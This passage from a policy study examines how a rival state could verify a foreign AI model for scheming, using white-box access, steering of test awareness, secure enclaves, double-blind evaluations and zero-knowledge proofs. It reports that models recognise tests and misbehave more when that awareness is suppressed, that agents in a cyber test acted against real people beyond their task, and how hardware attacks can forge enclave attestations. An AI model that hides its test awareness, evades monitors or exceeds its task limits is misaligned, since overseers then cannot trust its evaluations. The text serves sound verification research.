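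A has good reason to guard M's activations. They reveal parts of its design, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may fear someone could use them to reconstruct the model. A could instead let B send in an analysis program and return only the scores. But A would then want to read the program first, and Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for this kind of audit let the developer see what the auditor is doing. (Secure enclaves might hide each side's secrets from the other.)

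Another difficulty is that B can't build the describing tool for M at home, because the tool starts out as a copy of the model it examines. A must either train the tool or let B train it on A's machines. If A is dishonest, it could train the tool to leave out any mention of tests. B could tell M outright that it is being tested and check whether the tool reports this, but that would catch only a careless fraud.

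### Turning down the sense of being tested

Researchers can read a model's activations and can also change them, which they call steering. To find the pattern for test awareness, Anthropic recorded activations on prompts in which an agent recognises a test and on matching prompts in which it does not. It then subtracted one set from the other and could suppress the resulting pattern while the model worked.

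Anthropic suppressed three patterns related to being tested or watched in an early version of Mythos Preview, using random patterns as a control. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

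Mythos Preview may have had little deception to hide, or the steering may have removed only part of its awareness. Anthropic kept the steering weak, at roughly the highest strength that did not garble the output, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Steering comes closest to showing B what M would do on a real night. It need not reveal much, because B could receive only the steered answers. A would probably insist on a fixed list of patterns, because if B could choose freely, it could look for patterns that switch off M's refusals.

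If A gave B a fake control that did nothing, M would behave just as well whether it was on or off, and B might wrongly conclude that M's awareness of being tested made no difference. To guard against this, B should supply its own pairs of prompts for finding the pattern and check that M mentions tests less often when the control is on. B could also ask A to apply the same method to an older model known to misbehave more when steered.

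### How much access outsiders should have

In their May 2026 proposal, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies, argue that evaluators with only black-box access must now assume that the model may recognise the test and that this affects the result. They therefore want evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model and to have access to at least its raw chain of thought, its activations, the relevant tools and versions with fewer safeguards. They also argue that if a company steers its model to reduce test awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

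These requests follow a rule of parity, under which external testers should get access equivalent to what a company's internal testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or can do equally good work another way. Apollo Research would benefit from this rule because its business is testing models. But the o3 experiment supports its argument well, since nobody could have done that experiment with ordinary access. The steering results for Mythos Preview support it less strongly, because the extra access changed the picture of deception only slightly.

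Parity would be harder to apply between states because B may not know what access A's own testers had. If those testers saw only M's answers, parity would entitle B to nothing more, so B would do better to negotiate a fixed list of the access it will get.

Developers object to outside access on grounds of security and trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues list what developers want to protect besides the weights: the model's architecture, training methods and data, the way it generates answers, and its safeguards. Developers also want to know that outside testers keep to the agreed limits and store what they learn securely. They can check this by watching the testers, but then the testers can't keep their tests secret from the developers.

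After one early outside audit of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. That is plausible, and it may be a good reason for allies to share their methods, but a rival could offer the same help in order to see the test questions.

Tlaie and Farrell want deeper access but warn that remote testing is open to theft and tampering, including by other states. They would prefer to test on the developer's premises, though they considered this unfeasible in 2025. Apollo Research suggests isolated testing environments and leaves the technical details to later research.

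The European Union's rules partly cover evaluators' access to models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, the Code calls for rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations of the most capable models, using methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers. For a company's in-house testers, "adequate access" includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations and other internal data. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to clarify what state-of-the-art access means for external evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues note that the AI Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

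A and B could use the Code's list, but they would have to replace "as appropriate" with firmer wording. Unlike a company that wants to sell in Europe, a rival state has no reason to interpret that phrase generously.

### Where the test can take place

Export law may decide where B's examiners can work. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but exempts access through programming interfaces, websites and apps. Public comment closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register certain transfers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that the exemption applies even when an online service uses a restricted model. Beijing wants to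 oversee cases where the same model is put on servers abroad.

Suppose A were China. B's examiners could question M over the internet from home, but A could not simply install M in a data centre in a neutral country for the test. The draft goes further for some models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting large models trained on China's "core data", with restrictions on those trained on "important data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the proposed bans also cover the core technologies of agents serving key national information infrastructure, defence and core government affairs. That might well include an agent that runs an electricity grid, so the models that most worry a neighbour could be barred from leaving the country, even for a test.

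It is also uncertain how much the exemption for interfaces would cover. Ordinary questions and answers clearly qualify, but an interface that sent M's activations to B would be closer to transferring the technology itself, so A's lawyers could reasonably refuse it. B's examiners might have to travel to A for the deeper levels of access.

A host can also cut off access through an ordinary interface. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. This caused temporary shutdowns around the world because nobody could immediately verify users' locations. The government later eased the controls on Fable but restricted Mythos to selected American organisations. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign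 access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If B's confidence in M depends on repeated testing, A and B would need an agreement that exempts the examiners from such bans and specifies what B may conclude if A cuts the connection.

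## How secure enclaves prove what they are running

However much access A gives B through an interface, B has only A's word for which program and model answered. A secure enclave could give B better evidence, because its chip can produce a signed statement of the software it is running, which B can check from its own country. This procedure is called remote attestation.

### From locked memory to a signed statement

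On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read and change anything in its memory. An enclave is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access by all other software, including the operating system. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the company with their data.

The first enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Newer kinds, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can protect a whole virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), according to Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Large AI models do most of their work on graphics processors (GPUs), so they need protection there too. Nvidia introduced this protection with its Hopper generation of chips, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

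Suppose A and B have agreed on a small program, the test runner, which loads M, puts it through T and reports the score. B could then check what A is running in five steps:

1. A starts the test runner in an enclave. As the software loads, the hardware measures it, which means computing a fingerprint of the program and of the firmware underneath. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
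2. B sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before. The reply must contain this number, so A cannot send an old statement again.
3. The chip puts the measurement and B's number into a statement. The test runner can add data of its own, such as the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. The chip signs all this with a secret key that should never leave the hardware.
4. B checks the signature. It uses a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
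5. B compares the measurement with the value it expects.

B must not get the expected measurement from A. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the enclave's software with its build instructions, so anyone can read the code, build the same program and calculate the measurement. B's engineers could do this at home before the test.

### What B can conclude

B receives a file of a few kilobytes. If every check succeeds and the hardware is sound, B can conclude that a genuine chip was running the agreed test runner when B sent its challenge, and that the runner loaded weights with a particular fingerprint. This is strong evidence that A ran the test honestly, because A could not have added a warning about examiners or replaced the grader with a lenient one without changing the measurement.

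B learns less about the other links. The fingerprint identifies a file, but B needs other evidence that the file is M and that A uses the same file in the control rooms. The statement also does not make T a better test.

The measurement also describes the software only as it was when loaded. If the test runner has a flaw that lets A take control later, the measurement will still match. B therefore has to examine the code closely, which is easier if the program is small. Schnabl and colleagues also run the model and the test inside a sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, so malicious code in either cannot interfere with the part that reports the result.

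B also may not know which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects users to enclaves. An attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server, then divert the connection so that the user encrypts data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects systems in real use, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp. B could send all 400 of its secret shifts to a compromised machine without noticing.

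### Whose keys a rival would accept

B's checks end at the manufacturer's master key, so B has to trust that key and the company behind it, which together form the root of trust. If a manufacturer chose to cheat, or was forced to by its government, it could certify a key that belonged to no enclave and use it to sign any statement it liked. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, lists trust in the hardware's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of keys among the requirements of this approach.

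Four American companies, Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, make most of the well-known secure enclaves. A Chinese inspector checking an American model on their chips would have to trust that no American agency could obtain a false certificate. Even a manufacturer that had never issued one would find this very hard to prove.

If an American inspector checked a Chinese model on the same chips, it would have less reason to doubt the manufacturer. But China would have to load one of its most valuable models into American hardware and rule out any hidden way of reading the memory. It could disconnect the machine from outside networks, which would help, though the signed statement and the results would still have to leave the building. Chinese chips would reverse these worries:

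| | On American chips | On Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| American model, Chinese inspector | China fears a forged statement | The United States fears for its weights |
| Chinese model, American inspector | China fears for its weights | The United States fears a forged statement |

In each case the inspector also has to worry about its questions, since hardware that leaks weights could leak those too.

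Chinese manufacturers offer enclaves. Hygon's server processors, which descend from an AMD design, support encrypted virtual machines and attestation under Hygon's own keys. Huawei has built an enclave feature into its Kunpeng processors. It is less clear whether Chinese AI accelerators, the chips that would mainly run a large model, offer protection comparable to Nvidia's.

The two states could use both kinds of chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. They note that this makes the result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. If each make of chip independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a back door, the chance that both have one, leaving B with no attestation it can trust, is 1 per cent.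 But the chance that at least one has a back door, through which someone could steal the weights or the questions, is 19 per cent. A would probably object more than B.

An agreement would also depend on the manufacturers' commercial plans. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is replacing SGX, its older type of enclave, with TDX. A treaty that named a particular product could remain in force after the product was discontinued, so the two states would need a procedure for approving replacements.

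### Attackers who can open the server

Even if both states trust the manufacturer, A can tamper with the chips after delivery. The servers are in A's building, so B must assume that A has opened them. Researchers have published several attacks since autumn 2025 that show how serious this risk is.

The Hacker News (2025) reported on an attack on secure enclaves called WireTap. KU Leuven says its researchers and their colleagues used a device costing less than 50 euros for another, Battering RAM. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed a third, TEE.fail, which SecurityWeek covered. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent attack, from September 2026, and puts the cost of its parts at $159.

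| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Products affected | What the attacker can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access | Intel SGX on older servers | Secrecy and integrity |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older servers | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's GPU protection | Secrecy and attestation |
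| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, secrecy, integrity and attestation |

A would already have all the access in the table. A thief would have to get into the data centre first, but could then carry out TEE.fail in three minutes, according to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

TEE.fail exposes the secret keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with these keys can run AI workloads with no enclave protection. A could put a tamer model through T on an open machine, read B's questions as they arrived, and still send B a statement with a valid signature. Keysight (2025) points out that someone checking an attestation cannot know whether it was signed with a stolen key. Each processor has its own key, so B could make keys stolen from other machines useless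 by accepting statements only from a short list of registered processors. But those processors would also be in A's building, where A could try to extract their keys.

DDRop lets an attacker make a doctored program look like the approved one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the researchers overwrote the measurement an Intel TDX virtual machine uses to prove what software it started with. They also read another virtual machine's private memory, but only in TDX's default mode. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the forgery works even in the stronger optional mode. This result should worry B most, because A would not need to break into the approved test runner. A could start its own version, forge the measurement, and wait for B to send the questions.

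The manufacturers mostly replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) still excludes physical attacks of this type from what the company promises to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fixes for TEE.fail, for the same reason. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and the British chip designer Arm gave similar answers about Battering RAM.

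AMD has made at least one exception. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in December 2025 for a different attack that also needs physical access, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope. AMD had refused to fix an earlier attack, which it described in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

After WireTap, the advice was to keep servers in secure premises and to choose cloud providers with independent physical security. This makes sense for a bank renting computers from a reputable company, but not for one state inspecting another, because the host, which B suspects, provides the physical security.

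Enclaves are still useful between allies, who mostly worry about mistakes. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system would catch mixed-up audit results or the accidental use of the wrong model version. A wary partner might also accept an attestation, since forging one would require opening servers and fitting hidden equipment, which technicians might notice and report. But according to the workshop summary, attestations from inside a rival state's data centre are probably not enough by themselves. It suggests adding measurements from outside the chips, such as power consumption.

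### Models too large for one chip

Many enclaves cannot yet hold the models that B would most want to test. According to the workshop summary, current enclave technology is typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a Hopper chip, has 80 gigabytes, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them and leave no room for the model's working data. Every chip and the connections between them would need protection. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the GPU protection then available did not work across several GPUs.

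Their own prototype ran a model with only 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, and they still compressed it by storing each weight less precisely. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU without an enclave. If a simulated shift took 20,000 tokens, the 400 shifts of T would take about 50 days at the slower speed and 11 hours at the faster. The enclave caused little of the delay, since the same compressed model produced only 2.04 tokens a second outside it on the same number of processor cores. The researchers expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

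Compression can also change what B is testing. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version, although it could also process less text at a time. Schnabl and colleagues would do the compression inside an enclave and publish an attestation linking the two versions. B would then know that the compressed model came from M, but not whether it would deceive people as often as M. Since B is looking for rare failures, even a small change in behaviour could matter.

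### Enclosures, open designs and proofs

A sealed enclosure that reacts to tampering can help protect a server from its owner. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, and the enclosure destroys the chip if anyone interferes. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test such a device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The workshop summary still listed enclosures as a need in May 2026. It also mentions work by Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute on detecting tampering through the hardware's physical properties. An enclosure that only recorded tampering would spare the chip, but B would need a trustworthy way to read the record.

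Some manufacturers are building tamper resistance into their chips. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is doing this. The protection is apparently for AMD's Versal Gen 2 line, not for the server processors targeted in the published attacks.

Open hardware designs could reduce the need to trust a manufacturer. At the workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots discussed ways to develop hardware that outsiders can inspect for vulnerabilities. Chinese and American engineers could check the same design for back doors. They would still have to confirm that the factory built that design and that nobody altered the chips on the way to A's data centre.

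Software is easier to check than a finished chip, because B can build its own copy. For the most important parts, the two states could use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a stated property. This has traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how less laborious formal verification could eliminate many vulnerabilities in software and hardware.

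Such proofs could suit rival states well, because B can run them through a proof checker on its own computers and need not trust whoever wrote them, even if A's engineers did. B's engineers would still have to read exactly what each proof covers, since a proof might rule out memory errors only for inputs up to a set size. For the test runner, B would want a proof that nothing except the final score can leave the enclave.

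Such a proof would make the attestation more valuable, since B would know both which program A had started and what that program could not do. But the proof would assume that the hardware runs the program correctly, and an attacker with physical access can break that assumption. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that DDRop works even when the software in the protected machine has no bugs.

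## Running a secret test on a secret model

An enclave would help A and B most if A could load its weights and B its questions without either seeing what the other had loaded. A could never undo a leak of its weights, while B could replace leaked questions but might never find out that they had leaked.

Test questions often leak without anyone cheating. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

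### A protocol for two secrets

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues designed the Attestable Audits protocol for this situation. A fresh enclave first creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can decrypt it. The enclave includes the public key in its attestation. A and B check the attestation, then A sends in M's encrypted weights and B sends in the encrypted questions and grading program. The enclave decrypts the files, takes their fingerprints and runs the test. It then releases one combined result, with a signed statement linking the result to both fingerprints, and shuts down.

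The statement goes into a public log, so A cannot withdraw a bad result and B cannot later claim that M was given a different test. A could still run its own tests beforehand, but not with questions it has never seen.

The prototype ran Meta's publicly available model Llama 3.1 in Amazon's enclaves. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising articles and responding to toxic chat messages. Inside the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors relative to the GPU, without the enclave. At 20,000 tokens a shift, the 400 shifts of T would cost about $460 instead of $10, which is a negligible expense for a government.

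As configured, the prototype could not have run T, because it could handle at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The researchers skipped anything longer. They describe this as a practical choice and not a limit of the protocol, but the questions they did run were much shorter than T, which covers a night in a control room.

### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

Anthropic and the UK institute had tried a similar procedure in 2024, using public files. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, as a stand-in for its own. The institute hosted five rows of a biology dataset. The test ran in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud.

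PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Each side first provided a mock file with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real files. Both sides then had to approve the code before the enclave would run it.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Some wanted a simpler sign that everything was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. That might be enough for allies, but rivals would want to read every line of code behind it, which could take months for a real model and a real test.

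The rehearsal also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher. This did not matter for GPT-2, but A would not accept it for M.

### Google's model and outsiders' questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had something to keep secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

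Two outside organisations tested it. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

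1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can also switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
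5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, and may black out secret passages in the code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on.

The blacked-out passages are meant to hide the architecture, which the rehearsal left exposed. Secret code is still made of small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, and most of them come from public software libraries. The two sides agree on a list of operations that cannot send data anywhere, and a program checks that the hidden passages use only those. In principle, B could accept code from A that it cannot read, because the code could not pass on B's questions.

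In the pilot this worked only in part. Gemini's code relied on Google's own components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

The test ran on a single H100 attached to a server with Intel TDX. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical report gives neither safety scores nor the number of prompts used, so its main finding is that the procedure worked. It puts the enclave's overhead at less than 5 per cent, but this figure comes from Nvidia, not from a measurement in the pilot.

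### Google on both sides of the check

Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Trask and colleagues rely on the usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud company cannot look inside one or fake its results unless it colludes with the chip's manufacturer. As further safeguards, they say anyone should be able to rebuild all but the lowest layers of the enclave's software from public source code, and each side should be able to verify the attestation without relying on a central service.

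The pilot did not fully provide either safeguard. The operating system's source code is open, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds, because they require private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The report acknowledges that this requires more trust in Google and leaves the problem to future work.

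The argument about collusion is also too strong. The report states that a cloud company could not read an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. But TEE.fail and DDRop both broke the secrecy of Intel TDX without Intel's help.

None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. Isaac and colleagues mainly wanted to stop a model from seeing test questions in advance. The safeguards seem strong enough to prevent accidents, and AVERI and the Singapore institute could also consider Google's reputation and legal obligations. If A ran both the servers and the service that verified them, B would have much less reason to trust the result.

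### Instruments inside the enclave

The Gemini pilot gave evaluators the model's responses but not the white-box access that Apollo Research (2026) wants them to have. An enclave could provide that access if it let B measure what happens inside M without letting B copy M.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes running the evaluation in an enclave that protects both the model and the test. A standard interface gives evaluators useful signals from inside the model but not the weights. A filter controls what leaves the enclave to limit how much anyone could extract.

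The filter matters because internal signals can be enormous. If M has 80 layers, each producing 6,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full recording of T's eight million tokens would fill nearly eight terabytes, about four times the size of a two-terabyte file of weights. B needs very little of this data. For each shift, it might ask only whether the pattern for test awareness was active, and receive a single number.

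The design also includes three ways to deploy the facility, each dividing trust differently, to encourage more companies to take part. A and B would mainly have to choose whether A, B or a third party guards the machines.

According to its analysis, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but someone still has to build the interface for internal signals and test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a similar gap across the field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

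Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has built part of a similar system. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain recorded internal signals from GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, inside an enclave. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on access and on what could leave the enclave. Both writers work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells such services, so they have an interest in the result.

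The size of the model is the most encouraging part. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) noted that PySyft and enclaves had handled only a small language model, and called for significant gains in efficiency. GLM-5.1 ran across eight protected GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues could not have done this with the technology they described a year earlier. But larger clusters bring a new risk. The organisers of the 2024 rehearsal warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information.

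Protection added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. The measuring tool interrupts the model at each step, so the processor and the GPU exchange many more messages, and the enclave encrypts every one. These percentages exclude the time taken by the measuring. In the detailed timings, apparently for another model, a job that took 0.445 seconds with neither measurement nor protection took 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long. B could probably tolerate that slowdown for 400 shifts.

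### Fitting a scheming test into an enclave

A harmful-content test like the one in the Gemini pilot consists mainly of prompts and responses. T is harder to fit into an enclave, because each shift is a long conversation between M and a simulated control room. The enclave has to hold M, a second model to play the engineers and equipment, and probably a third to grade the transcripts. If B used its own best models for these jobs, it would put their weights at risk too. It could use publicly available models instead, but the simulation would be less convincing, which would make it easier for M to recognise the test.

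M's tools cause another difficulty. The seven-step procedure relies on both sides approving all the code in advance, but an agent may write new code during the test. T can avoid this by having the second model simulate the replies from M's tools, as in the UK institute's study. A test that let M run real programs would need a very strong sandbox.

People may also need to watch such a test while it runs. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming them (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). But anyone watching M live inside a sealed enclave would also see B's questions or A's secrets. The two states could cut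 the enclave off from the internet and install a monitoring program that stops the test at signs of danger, but they would have to agree on that program in advance.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the run would stop. For that to work, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test, since a fingerprint taken only at loading would not reflect later tampering.

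### If only a score comes out

Suppose the enclave reports that M failed 3 of the 400 shifts. B will want to know what happened in those three. In the UK institute's study, every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm. A would point this out, and B would have no transcripts to check whether these three were false alarms too.

A perfect score would be just as hard to interpret. M might have behaved well, but it might also have refused many of the tasks. At the 62 per cent refusal rate the institute recorded for Sonnet 4.5, B would have only 152 useful shifts out of 400. The simulation might also have crashed, or M might have written in half of its transcripts that this was obviously a test.

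B can recover some of this information by asking the enclave for more numbers, such as counts of refusals, crashed runs, and mentions of testing. The enclave could also report how many of 50 planted transcripts of cheating the grader caught. A count between 0 and 400 carries less than 9 bits of information, so ten such counts would reveal about as much as a dozen typed characters, and A should have little objection to releasing them.

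But B has to choose the counts before the test, so it must guess what might go wrong. Nobody would have set up a counter for something like Claude Mythos Preview's widened margin of error. Counts also cannot distinguish lies from mistakes.

This problem is smaller for capability tests. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, tests whether models can work out their own situation and get around oversight. A program could often score such a test without judging intent, for instance by checking whether M switched off a monitor. But with the strongest models, B has to rely mostly on propensity tests, which require people to read transcripts.

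### If the transcripts come out

The transcripts of all 400 shifts would total about 32 megabytes. A two-terabyte model is more than 60,000 times larger, so B could not smuggle the weights out in the transcripts, even if every character were part of a code. B would still get six million words of transcripts, including M's reasoning if A allowed that, and could use them to train its own model. If the shifts were based on real records, B would also learn how A runs its electricity grid and how its engineers respond in an emergency.

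If A received the transcripts, it would learn B's questions, and B could never safely use them again. The Gemini pilot avoided this by sending the responses only to the evaluators. Google revealed little, because anyone can pay for answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A would reveal much more if M is not on sale and the transcripts include its reasoning.

Sending transcripts to only one side also makes disputes hard to settle. If B announced that M had falsified a report in shift 212, A would have no way to check. The enclave could give B a signed fingerprint of each transcript and publish the full list. B could then show A the transcript of shift 212, and A could confirm that B had not invented it. This would reveal one of B's 400 questions, which seems acceptable if it proves a failure.

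The two states could instead let B's experts read the transcripts in a closed room and leave with only an agreed form. At 250 words a minute, the reading would take about 400 hours, or a working week for ten people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that onsite evaluations are common in nuclear power, whereas most outside evaluators of advanced AI have not had access to developers' live internal systems. A closed room would limit copying, but B's experts could still remember what they read, and whoever owned the room could hide a camera in it.

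An AI model inside the enclave could read the transcripts and answer B's questions. In October 2026 UK AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. It also helps them check their interpretation against the transcript, but B could not do that from outside the enclave. The model reading the transcripts might also miss the same things as the AI grader, and B would have no independent way to find out.

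Releasing a sample would probably be the best compromise for wary partners. B would receive every flagged transcript and 40 of the unflagged ones, which the enclave would choose at random after the test. If the grader had missed ten failures among 400 unflagged transcripts, B would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had missed only one, the chance would be 10 per cent. A sample can therefore reveal that a grader is careless, but it will usually miss a single well-hidden lie. A rival host might refuse to release even 40 transcripts, and B would then have to decide how far to trust the counts alone.

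## Proving the computation with mathematics or by running it again

An enclave leaves B dependent on chips in A's building. Two other methods avoid this. A can attach a zero-knowledge proof to M's answers. The proof shows that a computation gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about the secret numbers behind it. The two states can instead use recomputation, which means keeping a full record of the test and running it again on a machine they both trust.

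### How A could prove an answer

Suppose M has written a shift report, and B wants to know that the words came from M's weights and not from one of A's engineers. A proof takes four steps:

1. A commits to the weights. The fingerprint is of a special kind, which lets A later prove facts about the weights without showing them.
2. A turns M's arithmetic into constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. Say one step multiplies the inputs 2 and 4 by the secret weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results to get y. The constraint is 2w₁ + 4w₂ − y = 0. For steps such as rounding, A shows that the input and output stand side by side in a published table.
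3. A produces the proof. B could check every equation, but it would need the weights and at least as much computing power as M itself. A instead encodes its long lists of numbers as polynomials, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d values of x. If A changes a single number, its polynomial therefore differs from the correct one almost everywhere, and a check at one random x will almost certainly expose the change. If d is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ values to choose from, the chance of missing it is less than 1 in 10³¹. A also mixes in random numbers that hide the weights without upsetting the checks.
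4. B checks the proof on its own computer, using the commitment, the question and M's answer.

A calculates the random x from a fingerprint of everything it has committed to so far, so B doesn't have to supply x while A works, and A cannot pick a convenient value. B doesn't need access to A's building and doesn't have to trust A's chips, because even a machine that A has tampered with cannot produce a valid proof of a false result.

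### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that could handle many kinds of model but was practical only for very small ones. The system ran a model on test data, made a proof for each item, and bundled the proofs into a certificate for the whole evaluation. A handwritten-digit recogniser with 3,600 weights needed 0.3 seconds per proof. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights, needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), and the prover had to hold a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking that proof took 2.69 seconds.

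The proof for the language model was slow because the model performs many operations. An image generator with four times as many weights needed only 142 seconds, since it performed about a quarter as many operations. In this system, a language model also needs a separate proof for every token. At 46 minutes per proof, one machine would take about 700 years to prove the eight million tokens of T, although A could make many of the proofs in parallel.

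Systems designed specifically for language models are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares a new system of that name with earlier ones and reports that zkLLM (2024) could prove an answer from a model with up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. The system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), built for smaller models, took about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor.

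The largest model tested so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Anthropic and its academic partners used it to test FlashProve, which they released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that proofs like FlashProve's could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

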